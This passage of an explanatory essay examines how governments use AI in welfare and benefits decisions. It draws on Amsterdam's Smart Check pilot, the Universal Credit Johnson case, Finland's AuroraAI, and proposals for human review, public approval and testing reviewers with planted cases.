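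These gaps are modest on a 100-point scale, and the answers were about hypothetical systems. They would barely show in a general opinion poll. About 20% of the American sample were on benefits, so the overall average would be only 1.2 points below the average for the other 80%, but 4.7 points above the average for claimants. An agency that followed the overall average would mostly be following the views of people whose claims the system will never decide.

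In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Compared with other people, claimants put nearly as much weight on avoiding wrongful rejections but only about half as much on speed. Faster decisions are one of the main things governments promise from AI in benefits, so it is worth finding out whether claimants want them given the trade-offs.

Dong and colleagues also told some of the British participants that claimants could appeal against a rejection, but this made no significant difference to whether participants preferred the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a summary of the research, calls for agencies to involve vulnerable groups in developing such systems. The experiments support asking claimants what they want, but didn't test whether involving them leads to a better system.

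### What Cambridgeshire residents asked for

The Cambridgeshire dialogue ran from November 2025 to May 2026. ai@cam used residents' first discussions, including a workshop for 29 of them, to set its criteria for funding AI projects in local councils. It chose six projects and then brought 26 residents together to question the people running them.

The residents asked many of the questions that a design team should ask. One project aims to help people bid for social housing, and a participant asked why it needed AI for what sounded like a filtered website search. Another project uses cameras on bin lorries to detect dumped rubbish. Several people suggested that refuse crews could record it themselves with the same cameras, and one thought the council should reduce its £40 charge for collecting bulky waste. Residents were more enthusiastic about a tool that matches maps in planning applications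 to official ones, since the work is repetitive and the time saved is easy to measure. But they worried that staff would lose the skills they need to check the tool.

They wanted councils to involve service users at every stage, from design to monitoring, and to publish figures from before and after each system was introduced. They also asked councils to put any savings back into services, to keep staff capable of running a service without AI, and to be honest about projects that fail and willing to stop them.

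The group was small, and ai@cam had chosen the six projects before the residents saw them. The organisers had aimed to recruit people broadly like the UK population. For the second phase they added three participants to include more people from lower socio-economic groups, particularly those with experience of social housing. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that this was sensible, because a typical cross-section of the public contains few people who depend on the service in question. Participants who knew social housing quickly pointed out that the bidding project wouldn't create more homes, and one feared it would "give people false hope".

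## Where does human-centred design fail?

Amsterdam did several things that the Cambridgeshire residents wanted from their councils. It showed a planned AI system to people on welfare, tested it for bias, told the public how it worked, and dropped it when the results were disappointing. But the claimants' representatives had asked the city to stop 20 months before it did.

### Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's initial check. The city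 hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. In one internal document, it projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since people who receive welfare by mistake may have to pay it back.

The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as their assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The developers picked a type of model that lets staff see how it reached a score.

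Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud algorithm on 3,400 past investigations, so the algorithm could pick up any prejudice in past investigators' judgements. These cases were also unlike ordinary applications. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

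The plan also included reviewers. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, one official would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would make the decision.

### The claimants' council says no

In autumn 2021, about two years into the work, the city presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council got the developers to use fewer characteristics and remove age. But in March 2022, after two more meetings, it called for the experiment to stop. It argued that scoring applicants affected their fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

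Rough numbers help explain the objection. If caseworkers flag 70 of every 1,000 applicants and half of those flagged have done nothing wrong, even a perfect model could spare only about 35 people an investigation, though it might also catch errors that caseworkers miss. To do either, the city would have to score all 1,000 applicants. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the scoring itself does, which no accuracy test can determine.

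Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted the council would ever have agreed. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may be right, but the council gave specific reasons, and the city had already acted on one of them by removing age.

### Testing and reweighting

The city ran its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and men 14% more often than women. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

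There are several ways to measure this kind of bias, and they can give conflicting results. The next table uses Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first model, from a set of applications, roughly half of which had a problem.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Had nothing wrong, per 100 applicants | 53 | 40 |
| Flagged, per 100 applicants | 35 | 53 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 100 applicants | 14 | 18 |
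| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Chance of a flag for someone with nothing wrong | 26% | 44% |

By most of these measures the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city decided to equalise the number of wrongful flags per 100 applicants, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. This leaves gaps on other measures. If the model wrongly flagged 14 of every 100 applicants in each group, a Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would have a 26% chance of being flagged and a non-Dutch one 35%, because fewer non-Dutch applicants in this data had nothing wrong.

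To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to cases where a non-Western applicant had a real problem and more weight to cases where one had no problem, and did the opposite for Western applicants. Afterwards the two groups had almost equal shares of wrongful flags. But Lighthouse Reports found that the model had become less fair to full-time parents, a group the correction did not target.

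The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which agencies rarely do before they bring in a model. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. By the spring of 2023, the city had good reason to think it had built a model that was fairer and better than the existing process.

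### The live pilot

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better than they were at choosing whom to flag. The bias had also reversed, so that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens more likely than others.

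Lighthouse Reports suspects that the city set the threshold score for flagging applications too low, which would be unsurprising because the training cases contained many more problems than ordinary applications do. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

According to a more favourable project overview on Openresearch.amsterdam, Smart Check appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer wrongful flags, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of accuracy are hard to reconcile, partly because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare both methods on the same applications.

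"Inconclusive" seems a fair description of the gap between women and men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the women and 8.2% of the men, the women's rate would be 22% higher. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a fifth of the time.

De Koning wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. In November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped it instead, because the city couldn't be sure the model didn't discriminate. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

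### Did consultation fail, or did testing succeed?

Critics say the consultation failed because the city could ignore the answer. The body representing claimants opposed the system, but the city tested it on claimants anyway. Elected politicians had little more influence. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

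Defenders can reply that a careful government ought to behave this way. Amsterdam found the fault during a pilot of a few months and gave up the system, whereas families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal suffered for years. The city also could not have learned of the fault from any meeting, since the model had passed its earlier tests.

Both readings are right, but they address different questions. The city's pilot successfully tested whether Smart Check was accurate and fair. The Participation Council had also asked whether the city should score claimants at all, which the pilot did not address. If the results had been good, the city would have faced the same objection, but it could have gained €2.4 million a year by overruling it.

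Stopping the pilot also returned claimants to caseworkers whose bias the city had just measured, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, and other advocates wished the city had worked on different problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living, the need to document every change in circumstances, and officials' distrust. A design team that had begun with claimants in 2019 might well have heard about these problems before anybody built a model.

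### When only the interface can change

The city had no power to resolve some of those complaints. A spokesperson told the Pulitzer Center that the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". Designers often find that another body controls the rule causing the harm.

The example of the cleaner's two paydays has a real counterpart in Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The benefit is calculated over monthly assessment periods that start from the date of a person's claim, and software reduces each month's payment according to the wages employers report for that period. Most people with children, or with an illness or disability that limits their work, can earn a certain amount, called the work allowance, before the reduction starts. In 2020, they lost 63p of benefit for each pound they earned above it.

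Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month and happened to claim on 31 August 2017. Her assessment periods therefore changed over at the end of each month, just when her employer paid her. If the last day of the month fell on a weekend, the wages arrived early. Two months' pay could then land in one period and none in the next. With the 2020 work allowance of £292 and her maximum award of about £950, the effect over two months would be:

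| | First month | Second month | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payday in each period | £836.60 | £836.60 | £1,673.20 |
| Both paydays in the first period | £539.24 | £950.00 | £1,489.24 |

One claimant loses £184 because she can't use her work allowance in a month without wages, which could happen several times a year. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) mentions a possible 85,000 claimants with the same problem. Claire Woods, one of the three other women in the case, had turned down a promotion because of it.

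A clearer online account could have helped Johnson plan for the bad months, but it couldn't have given her the £184. A warning before she applied would have helped more, because a claim on another date would have avoided the clash. Instead the jobcentre told her to apply there and then. To change her dates after that, she would have had to stop claiming for more than six months. The department suggested that claimants ask their employers for a different payday, which two of the women had tried without success.

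As early as January 2012, a minister wanted to let people paid monthly align their assessment period with their payday, but officials dropped the idea after further work. In court the department argued that a system for millions of people needs simple inputs that a computer can process, and that one exception would invite many others. The judges agreed that the regulations counted wages in the period when they arrived, but held unanimously that it was irrational to make no exception for something so predictable. Lady Justice Rose observed that anyone can work out the dates of weekends and bank holidays decades ahead. The government amended the regulations in November 2020.

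Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, describes the case as a collision between automated processes and the realities of claimants' lives. The ruling didn't remove every such collision, because the court dealt only with monthly wages. A cleaner paid every four weeks would still see her award drop sharply once a year.

Michigan could shorten its benefits form without changing any law. But in Universal Credit, the harm came from a regulation and the software that applied it, and four claimants had to go to court to get them changed.

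### When ambitions outrun law and data

Finland's AuroraAI programme (2020–2022) had human-centred design as its stated purpose. The Finnish Ministry of Finance's *Implementation of the national AuroraAI programme* describes a way of working "based on people's needs", in which AI would help people find the right services at the right time. The programme would organise these services around life events instead of government departments. Some early plans even included a "digital twin", a data model of each citizen that would help them choose their next steps in life.

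To do this, a system must know who someone is and have permission to combine records that different agencies hold. AuroraAI had neither to any useful extent. Ruostetsaari (2023) acknowledges in the programme's official final report, *Kansallisen tekoälyohjelma AuroraAI:n (AuroraAI-ohjelma) loppuraportti*, that the programme left out secure electronic identification, and that this may have made the results less useful to public authorities. A 2021 legal review had found that the network's legal basis still needed confirming. Tupasela, writing from experience as a member of the programme's ethics board, says in *Re-enchanted by AuroraAI* that it became clear very early that privacy limits would make recommendations either unworkable or too general to be useful.

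Little of AuroraAI reached the public. FCAI's *What we learned from AuroraAI* (2023) describes an add-on to Zekki, a website where young people answer ten questions about their wellbeing. In some larger cities, AuroraAI added its own recommendation to those social workers had compiled. It always recommended outreach youth work, whatever the young person answered. In October 2023 the government announced that it would switch the system off at the end of the year.

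The official evaluations are much more favourable. Independent evaluators, whose findings Ruostetsaari summarises, concluded that the programme had produced what it was supposed to and broadly met its goals, and they praised its openness. Participants at the programme's closing meeting also thought it a success, according to the minutes (Finnish Ministry of Finance, 2023). But the evaluators said that the goals were too general to assess properly. They had interviewed the programme's team, its partners and other stakeholders, who could judge how well the organisations worked together but not whether a 17-year-old had found the right service.

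The accounts even disagree about whether there was any AI. The official report lists a recommendation engine among the finished components, while Tupasela maintains the programme never produced an AI system that anyone could test. Both descriptions could fit an engine that gives everyone the same advice.

At a panel discussion in November 2023, Niko Ruostetsaari of the finance ministry defended AuroraAI as an experiment whose main results were legal findings about how governments in the EU may use data. He also said that critics were attacking early visions rather than the technology the programme had built, which is fair, since nobody built the digital twin. The legal findings are useful, but the programme spent €9.7 million, about 85% of its budget went on technology, and lawyers could have examined the main obstacles before the developers started. His own example of a helpful service,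 a message from the police that your passport is about to expire, requires only a date and a reminder, not AI.

### Consultation without power

Mona Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), warn of "participation-washing", in which a project gains credit for involving people who have little influence over it. They point out that people often contribute to AI without recognition, for example by labelling data, and that consultation tends to be brief. They would like to see long-term relationships in which communities share power over what gets built.

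AuroraAI shows that a project can be very open and still fail to reach the public. Any organisation could join its meetings, and nearly 1,700 people registered on its online forum, but Tupasela describes the programme as almost invisible to the citizens it was meant to serve.

Smart Check is a harder case because the Participation Council did change the model, but its members could only improve a system they had asked the city to abandon. The city carried on for 20 months after the claimants' refusal and stopped because of its own test results. The overview on Openresearch.amsterdam could still leave readers thinking that the claimants had prevailed, because it concludes that citizen participation played "a crucial role" in development and links the council's concerns to the final decision to stop.

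Officials have a respectable argument for overruling a group like this. Nobody elected the council, and 15 people can't speak for some 35,000 welfare recipients with different views. An elected city government answers to all of them and to everyone else. That is a reason to deny the council a veto, but it doesn't explain why the city waited two years to ask, or why elected members heard about the pilot so late. If officials mean to go ahead whatever people say, they should say so at the first meeting, so that volunteers can decide whether improving the details is worth their time.

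### "That wasn't real human-centred design"

Supporters of human-centred design can argue that none of the three cases counts as an example of it. Amsterdam chose a fraud model before asking claimants about it, the designers of Universal Credit had to work within a fixed rule, and the AuroraAI team talked mostly to organisations. These objections are fair because anyone can check the facts, and because the definition of human-centred design already required an agency to start with the people affected and judge the result by what happens to them.

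Saying that an agency did human-centred design wrong becomes a problem if people say it only after a failure. Michigan's form counts as human-centred design partly because it worked. If applications had taken longer afterwards, someone could have found a flaw in the process, such as too few rounds of testing or too little contact with people who never apply. If people explain every failure this way, no result can count as evidence against the method.

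To avoid this, one has to decide what counts as human-centred design before seeing the results. For instance, a project might qualify if the agency spoke to affected people before choosing a technology, let them change the aim as well as the details, and recorded outcomes for them before and after the system was introduced. One could then count how often qualifying projects fail. Nobody seems to have done this for government AI, and few projects might qualify. But if agencies can rarely meet the conditions, that is itself a weakness of the approach as government policy.

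Defenders of human review can make the same excuse by saying that Michigan's fraud investigators, who had no weekly wage figures, never provided *meaningful* review. It would be unfair to accept this excuse for designers but not for reviewers.

### When people want different things

Even a design team that does everything properly can face people whose interests conflict, most obviously claimants and taxpayers. Suppose that 1% of the 10,000 households on housing benefit hide some income and each receives 100 euros a month too much. If the agency asked every household for payslips once a year, and this caught all of them, it would save 120,000 euros a year. The other 9,900 households would each spend 20 minutes on the request, or 3,300 hours in total, so the public would gain about 36 euros for every hour that honest claimants lost. User research can measure the 20 minutes, but it can't settle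 whether the exchange is fair. That is a political decision, and claimants and taxpayers may well disagree about it.

Claimants don't all want the same thing. Someone who made an innocent mistake on an application may be glad that an official caught it before it turned into a debt, but a claimant whose application was correct gains nothing from the check.

Other conflicts involve people outside the service. In child protection, parents may want fewer investigations, while a child who needs one is unlikely to attend a design workshop. Tupasela describes a commercial conflict in the planning of AuroraAI, a network meant to recommend both public and private services. Some participants worried that excluding any firm would be anti-competitive, while others thought it unethical for a government service to suggest crystal healing to someone with cancer. Firms wanted access, and putting "the user"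 first didn't settle what competition law would allow.

Designers most easily overlook people who never apply. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to welfare but hadn't claimed it. These residents don't appear in records of past investigations, and a council of benefit recipients doesn't directly represent them. In the Pennsylvania food-benefit trial, people who didn't respond to the letters looked needier than those who did, so a team that interviews only applicants may be hearing from the better-off.

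To find these residents, as De Zwart suggests, the city would have to search the records of people who hadn't asked it for anything. The Participation Council had already objected to using personal data on this scale to find a few irregular applications. Many people would accept this search because its purpose is much kinder, but some who stay away from welfare do so because they don't want officials looking into their lives.

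### Why good services still get individual cases wrong

Even if everyone agreed on the aim, a design team would miss some problems because it can interview only some claimants. If a difficulty affects one claimant in 100, it would affect 100 of the 10,000 households, but a team that interviews 30 claimants at random has a 74% chance of meeting nobody affected. A pilot with 400 people would almost certainly include someone affected, but it would have a 96% chance of missing a problem unique to one household.

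A team can't cover every rare problem in a form, even the ones it knows about. The redesigned housing-benefit form includes a question about how often the cleaner's employer pays her, but none about the month when a payroll clerk enters a colleague's wages under her name. Adding one would waste other applicants' time. Somebody has to look at her bank statement, see that the money never arrived, and have the authority to correct the record.

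Rules have the same limit. Lord Justice Underhill, one of the judges in Johnson's case, accepted that any workable benefits system may need clear rules that don't fully reflect each person's circumstances, and that these will sometimes produce "very hard" results. He thought courts shouldn't strike down a rule for that reason alone. A claimant who gets such a result therefore needs an official who can help within the rules, or at least explain the decision and how to appeal.

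Fixing a general fault doesn't automatically fix every case it affected, either. In a later case, the department had awarded a claimant nothing in four assessment periods in 2020, again because two months' wages had fallen into one period. A lower tribunal knew about the Johnson ruling but decided it couldn't help. The Upper Tribunal's decision in *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023) set aside all four awards as unlawful and sent them back to the department to recalculate.

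## How can a government combine the two?

Redesign works best on errors that recur, and human review on errors that come up only once, so many agencies will need both. Someone still has to decide whether to use the system, and what evidence would show that the reviewers can do their job. Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which would make agencies answer both questions before launch. An agency would have to justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing, and couldn't use it until the public or an elected body had approved it.

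### The agency's written case

Green rules out some uses entirely because they cross what he calls a red line. His examples include police facial recognition and predictive policing, whose problems he thinks greater accuracy could not fix. Whether other uses are acceptable depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm counts as trustworthy only if its code, training data and development are open to scrutiny and it has passed tests of accuracy and fairness on the task in question, with stronger evidence required when the stakes are higher.

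| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows it helps | People decide alone |
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all of the decision | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows it helps |

One service can fall into several of these boxes. Working out a household's average income needs almost no discretion, while deciding whether to excuse a claimant who reported a change late needs a lot. The housing-benefit agency should therefore apply the table to each decision separately.

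If staff and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap online, and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. The agency should go ahead only if the tests suggest that the algorithm improves decisions and that staff can oversee it as planned. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

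### Public approval

Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before a city department may use a surveillance technology, it must publish a report on the proposed uses, impacts and governance. The City Council discusses the report at a public meeting and then approves or rejects the proposal.

For state and federal agencies he suggests the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed regulation, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them. Courts often check whether the agency has done this. The procedure is weaker than the Cambridge rule because the agency makes the final decision.

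Either procedure would probably have given Amsterdam's city council earlier notice of Smart Check.

### Objections to institutional oversight

The process takes time, and delay can hurt people too. If a new tool would prevent 50 wrongful suspensions a month, a six-month review would leave 300 households worse off. Green limits the process to high-stakes uses, which helps. Laboratory tests are also a poor guide to real casework. The public body could reasonably compromise by approving a small trial first, with conditions for stopping it, and voting on full use when the results are in.

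Cost is a harder problem for small agencies. The UK's local government ministry held sessions with 60 councils and heard that they lacked the skills to buy, use and govern AI tools, and that there were no clear minimum expectations on ethics, according to MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026). Few of these councils could run their own experiments. They could share the cost of testing a product that many of them want to buy. Each would still need a smaller test with its own staff because, as Green notes, people's responses to an algorithm depend on local details.

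The vendor, the agency or a well-organised group can also end up steering public review. Publishing the agency's evidence makes this harder, since opponents and journalists can read it. Green acknowledges that getting robust public participation is still "an open challenge". People also can't review systems they don't know about, and Worthy, Horvath and colleagues (2026) find it unclear what British councils are using AI for and how anyone can scrutinise it. Even if nobody steers the review, a majority vote could still approve a system that most claimants oppose, because claimants are a minority. The agency should have to answer their objections separately.

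Another objection is that nobody makes agencies prove that their existing decisions are good. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too, and they never had to pass a test. Green replies that other mechanisms already limit officials' discretion, and that rejecting an algorithm doesn't mean leaving everything as it is. A better answer is that his own test requires agencies to measure how good their staff's decisions are now, since they can't otherwise show that an algorithm improves them. If those decisions are poor, the agency should act on that even if it never buys the algorithm.

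### "Humans in the lead"

LOTI, the innovation body for London's councils, has a less formal idea called "human in the lead", which it first used to mean that a qualified person makes the final decision. LOTI's *Humans in the Lead*, published in May 2026, goes further by requiring that there always be a person who can control the process, explain why specific things happened and respond directly to residents. A reviewer who can clear the cleaner's flag at the end of the process may be unable to do any of these.

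The accompanying legal report, Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), examines four points where LOTI thinks people might be involved:

- an officer gives the model feedback while it is being trained
- a governance board or procurement team decides which tools to use
- an officer reviews the outputs and corrects errors
- a resident tells the council that an output is wrong.

Shoosmiths finds that the special rules on automated decisions mainly concern the last two. A council that considers only those rules could therefore focus on its reviewers and neglect the choice of tool, where a mistake affects everybody.

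LOTI's principle is useful for finding gaps, but it includes no test, so a council could announce that humans are in the lead without changing anything. It may also put too much on one person, since the officer who talks to residents seldom controls a vendor's software. Camden, a London borough, spreads the work more widely. The council's *Camden's Generative AI Pilot Programme* describes a data charter written with two panels of residents and a rule that a trained member of staff stays "in the loop" and is responsible for the work. However, the residents helped to set general principles, which gives them much less control than approving each system would.

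### Mapping a Dutch benefits algorithm

A council could find some of these gaps by mapping everything around the reviewer. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) did this in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* for Avola, a tool that caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city use to assess whether people qualify for welfare. Avola applies written legal rules and doesn't learn from data.

The researchers used a hazard analysis from safety engineering, where it has helped to prevent accidents in fields such as aviation. It looks for failures of control across a whole organisation instead of blaming a faulty part or a careless operator. The analysis has four steps:

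1. Name the losses to prevent, such as wrongly refusing someone benefits.
2. Draw a map of who controls what, and what feedback they get.
3. List the actions, or failures to act, that could lead to a loss. One is a caseworker approving a wrong recommendation.
4. Work out scenarios in which this could happen.

Of the eight people who took part, four worked for the city, two for civil society organisations, and two for municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between residents and the city. Six of the eight, including both ombudsman staff, corrected and added to a draft map based mainly on the city's public register of algorithms. De Troya and colleagues then used the combined map to write the scenarios.

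In one, a government database holds out-of-date information about a claimant. Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong facts, and the caseworker approves the refusal because she thinks software that "implements the law" can't be biased. When the claimant complains, the city passes the complaint to the caseworker handling the case. If nobody collates the complaints, the developers never learn there is a pattern. An ombudsman who investigates finds that the city's rights assessment mentions "legal tests" without describing them. It also gives no error rate, on the grounds that errors are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

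The city's register stresses that the caseworker has the final say, a promise that De Troya and colleagues call a "comforting but shaky reassurance". One participant pointed out that the register can't show the conditions caseworkers work under. A caseworker may be short of time, and if she departs from Avola's recommendation, she may have to write a justification for quality-control staff to check.

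The scenarios are hypothetical. Nobody watched caseworkers use Avola or counted its mistakes, and the researchers found no evidence in the assessment that it had violated anyone's rights. No claimants took part, and the ombudsman staff thought the map was a poor way to understand what happens to people. One observed that the link between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. But two three-hour workshops and some interviews produced a list of specific things to check, beginning with the missing error rate. An agency could hold similar workshops and interviews before launching a system, and include claimants.

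### Which flags does the housing-benefit agency need?

Suppose the housing-benefit agency starts with its 1,000 flags a year and traces them to three causes. It could then pilot a form that asks how often the employer pays and calculates the monthly average.

| Reason for the flag | Was the flag right? | Flags with old form | Flags with new form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-weekly pay, income reported correctly | No | 600 | 40 |
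| Four-weekly payslip figure entered as monthly income | Yes | 300 | 30 |
| Second job left out | Yes | 100 | 100 |

The new form removes most of the innocent mistakes and wrongful flags. It does nothing about people who leave out a second job, so the agency still needs to compare reported incomes with payroll records, though not necessarily with AI.

It also still needs reviewers. If every flag stops a household's payments unless a reviewer clears it, and reviewers catch 40% of wrongful flags, the results are:

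| | Wrongful flags | Cleared by reviewers | Households that wrongly lose payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old form, no review | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Old form, with review | 600 | 240 | 360 |
| New form, no review | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| New form, with review | 40 | 16 | 24 |

The redesign contributes more than human review in this example because all the wrongful flags have the same cause. If each had a different cause, a new form would prevent few of them and the agency would depend on its reviewers.

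Redesign also gives the reviewers more time for each flag. Reviewing 1,000 flags at 20 minutes each takes 333 hours. If the agency keeps the same staff for 170 flags, they have almost two hours for each, which is enough to telephone the household and wait for a payslip. If that raised the share of errors they catch to 80%, only eight households would wrongly lose payments.

### What the reviewer sees and can change

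The remaining cases need different kinds of judgement. Some depend on a fact, such as whether a payroll clerk entered a colleague's wages under the claimant's name. Others depend on what is fair. A man who forgot to report two weekends of bar work and a man who hid a full-time job have both left out income, and the payroll records can't show what either intended.

The reviewer therefore needs evidence she can check. LOTI's example of a bad output is "Risk score 9.2" with a list of keywords. Its better example describes what the system detected and includes a question about whether this matches the caseworker's own assessment. In the cleaner's case, a good screen would show the payments of 1,000 euros on 1 May and 29 May, the cleaner's answer about how often she is paid, and her telephone number.

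She also needs the power to clear the flag, correct the record so that the flag doesn't return next month, and continue the rent payments while she investigates. If she has to explain overriding the flag, she should also have to explain agreeing with it, because otherwise agreeing would be easier.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, would add "stop-the-line" authority and a limit on each reviewer's workload. This authority lets a reviewer pause the whole system without risking reprisals if she suspects a general fault. Ten similar flags from one employer in a morning would be a good reason to use it. The checklist also recommends that two people independently check a decision to withdraw funds. With only 170 flags, an agency could do this, as long as the second person doesn't see the first one's answer.

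### How the cleaner appeals

Before the agency stops someone's payments, it should write to them with the payment dates and the rule it thinks they broke. They should be able to reply by telephone or in person, and someone other than the original reviewer should decide their appeal.

The law may not guarantee the cleaner that much. In January 2026, Shoosmiths thought it unclear whether the British right to human intervention in a fully automated decision means that a person must decide again, or whether the agency could check the inputs and rerun the software. If the fault is in the rule, rerunning the software will give her the same answer.

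The agency should also count appeals by cause. If five appeals about one employer's payroll succeed, the design team has a problem to fix, even if a reviewer has corrected all five decisions.

### Planting known errors

The agency now has to check whether its reviewers are as good as it hopes, which it can do by giving them cases whose correct answers it already knows. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* reports that the Dutch data protection authority suggested this "mystery shopping" in draft guidance. The ICO's *Human review* lists it as an option for British organisations.

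Suppose the agency takes 200 thoroughly investigated old cases, changes the names and mixes them into the reviewers' queue before the new service starts. The flag is wrong in 100 of them and right in the rest.

| | Planted cases | Flags cleared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag is wrong | 100 | 70 | Detection rate: 70% |
| Flag is right | 100 | 5 | Spoiling rate: 5% |

The correct flags are essential. If the agency planted only wrongful ones, a reviewer who cleared everything would get a perfect score.

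With these rates, reviewers would clear 28 of the 40 wrongful flags expected in a year and mistakenly clear six or seven of the 130 correct ones. Twelve households would wrongly lose their payments, compared with the eight the agency had hoped for. Review is still clearly worthwhile, because 24% of the flags are wrong and the break-even error rate is about 7%. Given the uncertainty in the test, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 78%, and the spoiling rate from 2% to 11%.

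The test has practical problems. An invented claimant can't answer the telephone, so unless a colleague plays the part, the test will measure only desk work. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the test will overstate how well reviewers catch errors. The agency must also intercept the planted decisions before any letters go out.

Once the new form is in use, 200 planted cases a year would outnumber the 170 real flags. The agency could instead plant about 20 to keep reviewers alert, and measure their accuracy by having someone else reinvestigate every real case. The Dutch authority warns against using such tests to shift responsibility for the whole process onto the reviewer. If most reviewers miss the same planted error, the screen or the instructions probably need to change.

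### What the agency measures

Detection and spoiling rates measure how well the reviewers perform. To judge the service, the agency should record, before and after the change, how many households got the right amount on time, how long wrongful suspensions lasted and how many hours people spent dealing with them. It also needs to investigate a random sample of claims the system didn't flag, or it won't know how many overpayments and underpayments it is missing.

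LOTI recommends testing services with people who have little digital experience, limited access to technology or English as a second language. The agency should report results for these groups separately. It should also decide in advance which results would make it withdraw the system, since managers who have already paid for it will be tempted to ask for another year.

### When light review is enough

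Few services need all these checks. The EDPS accepts lighter oversight where the risk is lower. An agency can safely rely on spot checks when a mistake does little harm, is easy to reverse, and is obvious to someone with a reason to report it. Sorting consultation responses into themes and sending enquiries to the right department usually meet these conditions.

Help with applications can qualify too. LOTI's *Agentic AI in Council Services* proposes a shared AI "front door" for councils that would guide people through a request and ask for missing evidence before a caseworker sees it. If it wrongly asks the cleaner for a payslip she has already sent, she loses a few minutes, provided she can skip the question. The front door would also summarise submissions and flag risks for staff. Those outputs need more careful checking because the resident may never see them.

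Approving straightforward claims is another candidate, since the main risk is overpaying a few people.

### When neither approach justifies using AI

According to the EDPS, an agency shouldn't launch a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm. The old flagging system, with 60% of its flags wrong, clearly breaks this rule if a flag stops someone's payments, but the rule seems too strict if a flag only prompts a friendly phone call.

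An agency should also do without AI if it can't test the system, perhaps because the vendor won't disclose enough or because no one can establish the right answers. Sometimes people object to the system's purpose, as the claimants' council did in Amsterdam. Elected politicians have to settle such disputes, and if they agree with the claimants, the agency should drop the system, because neither human review nor better design would resolve the objection.

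If the housing-benefit agency also bought a model to predict which claimants meant to hide a second job, the model would be trained on officials' past guesses about people's intentions, so neither the model nor a reviewer could be checked against the truth. A caseworker can at least ask the claimant what happened.
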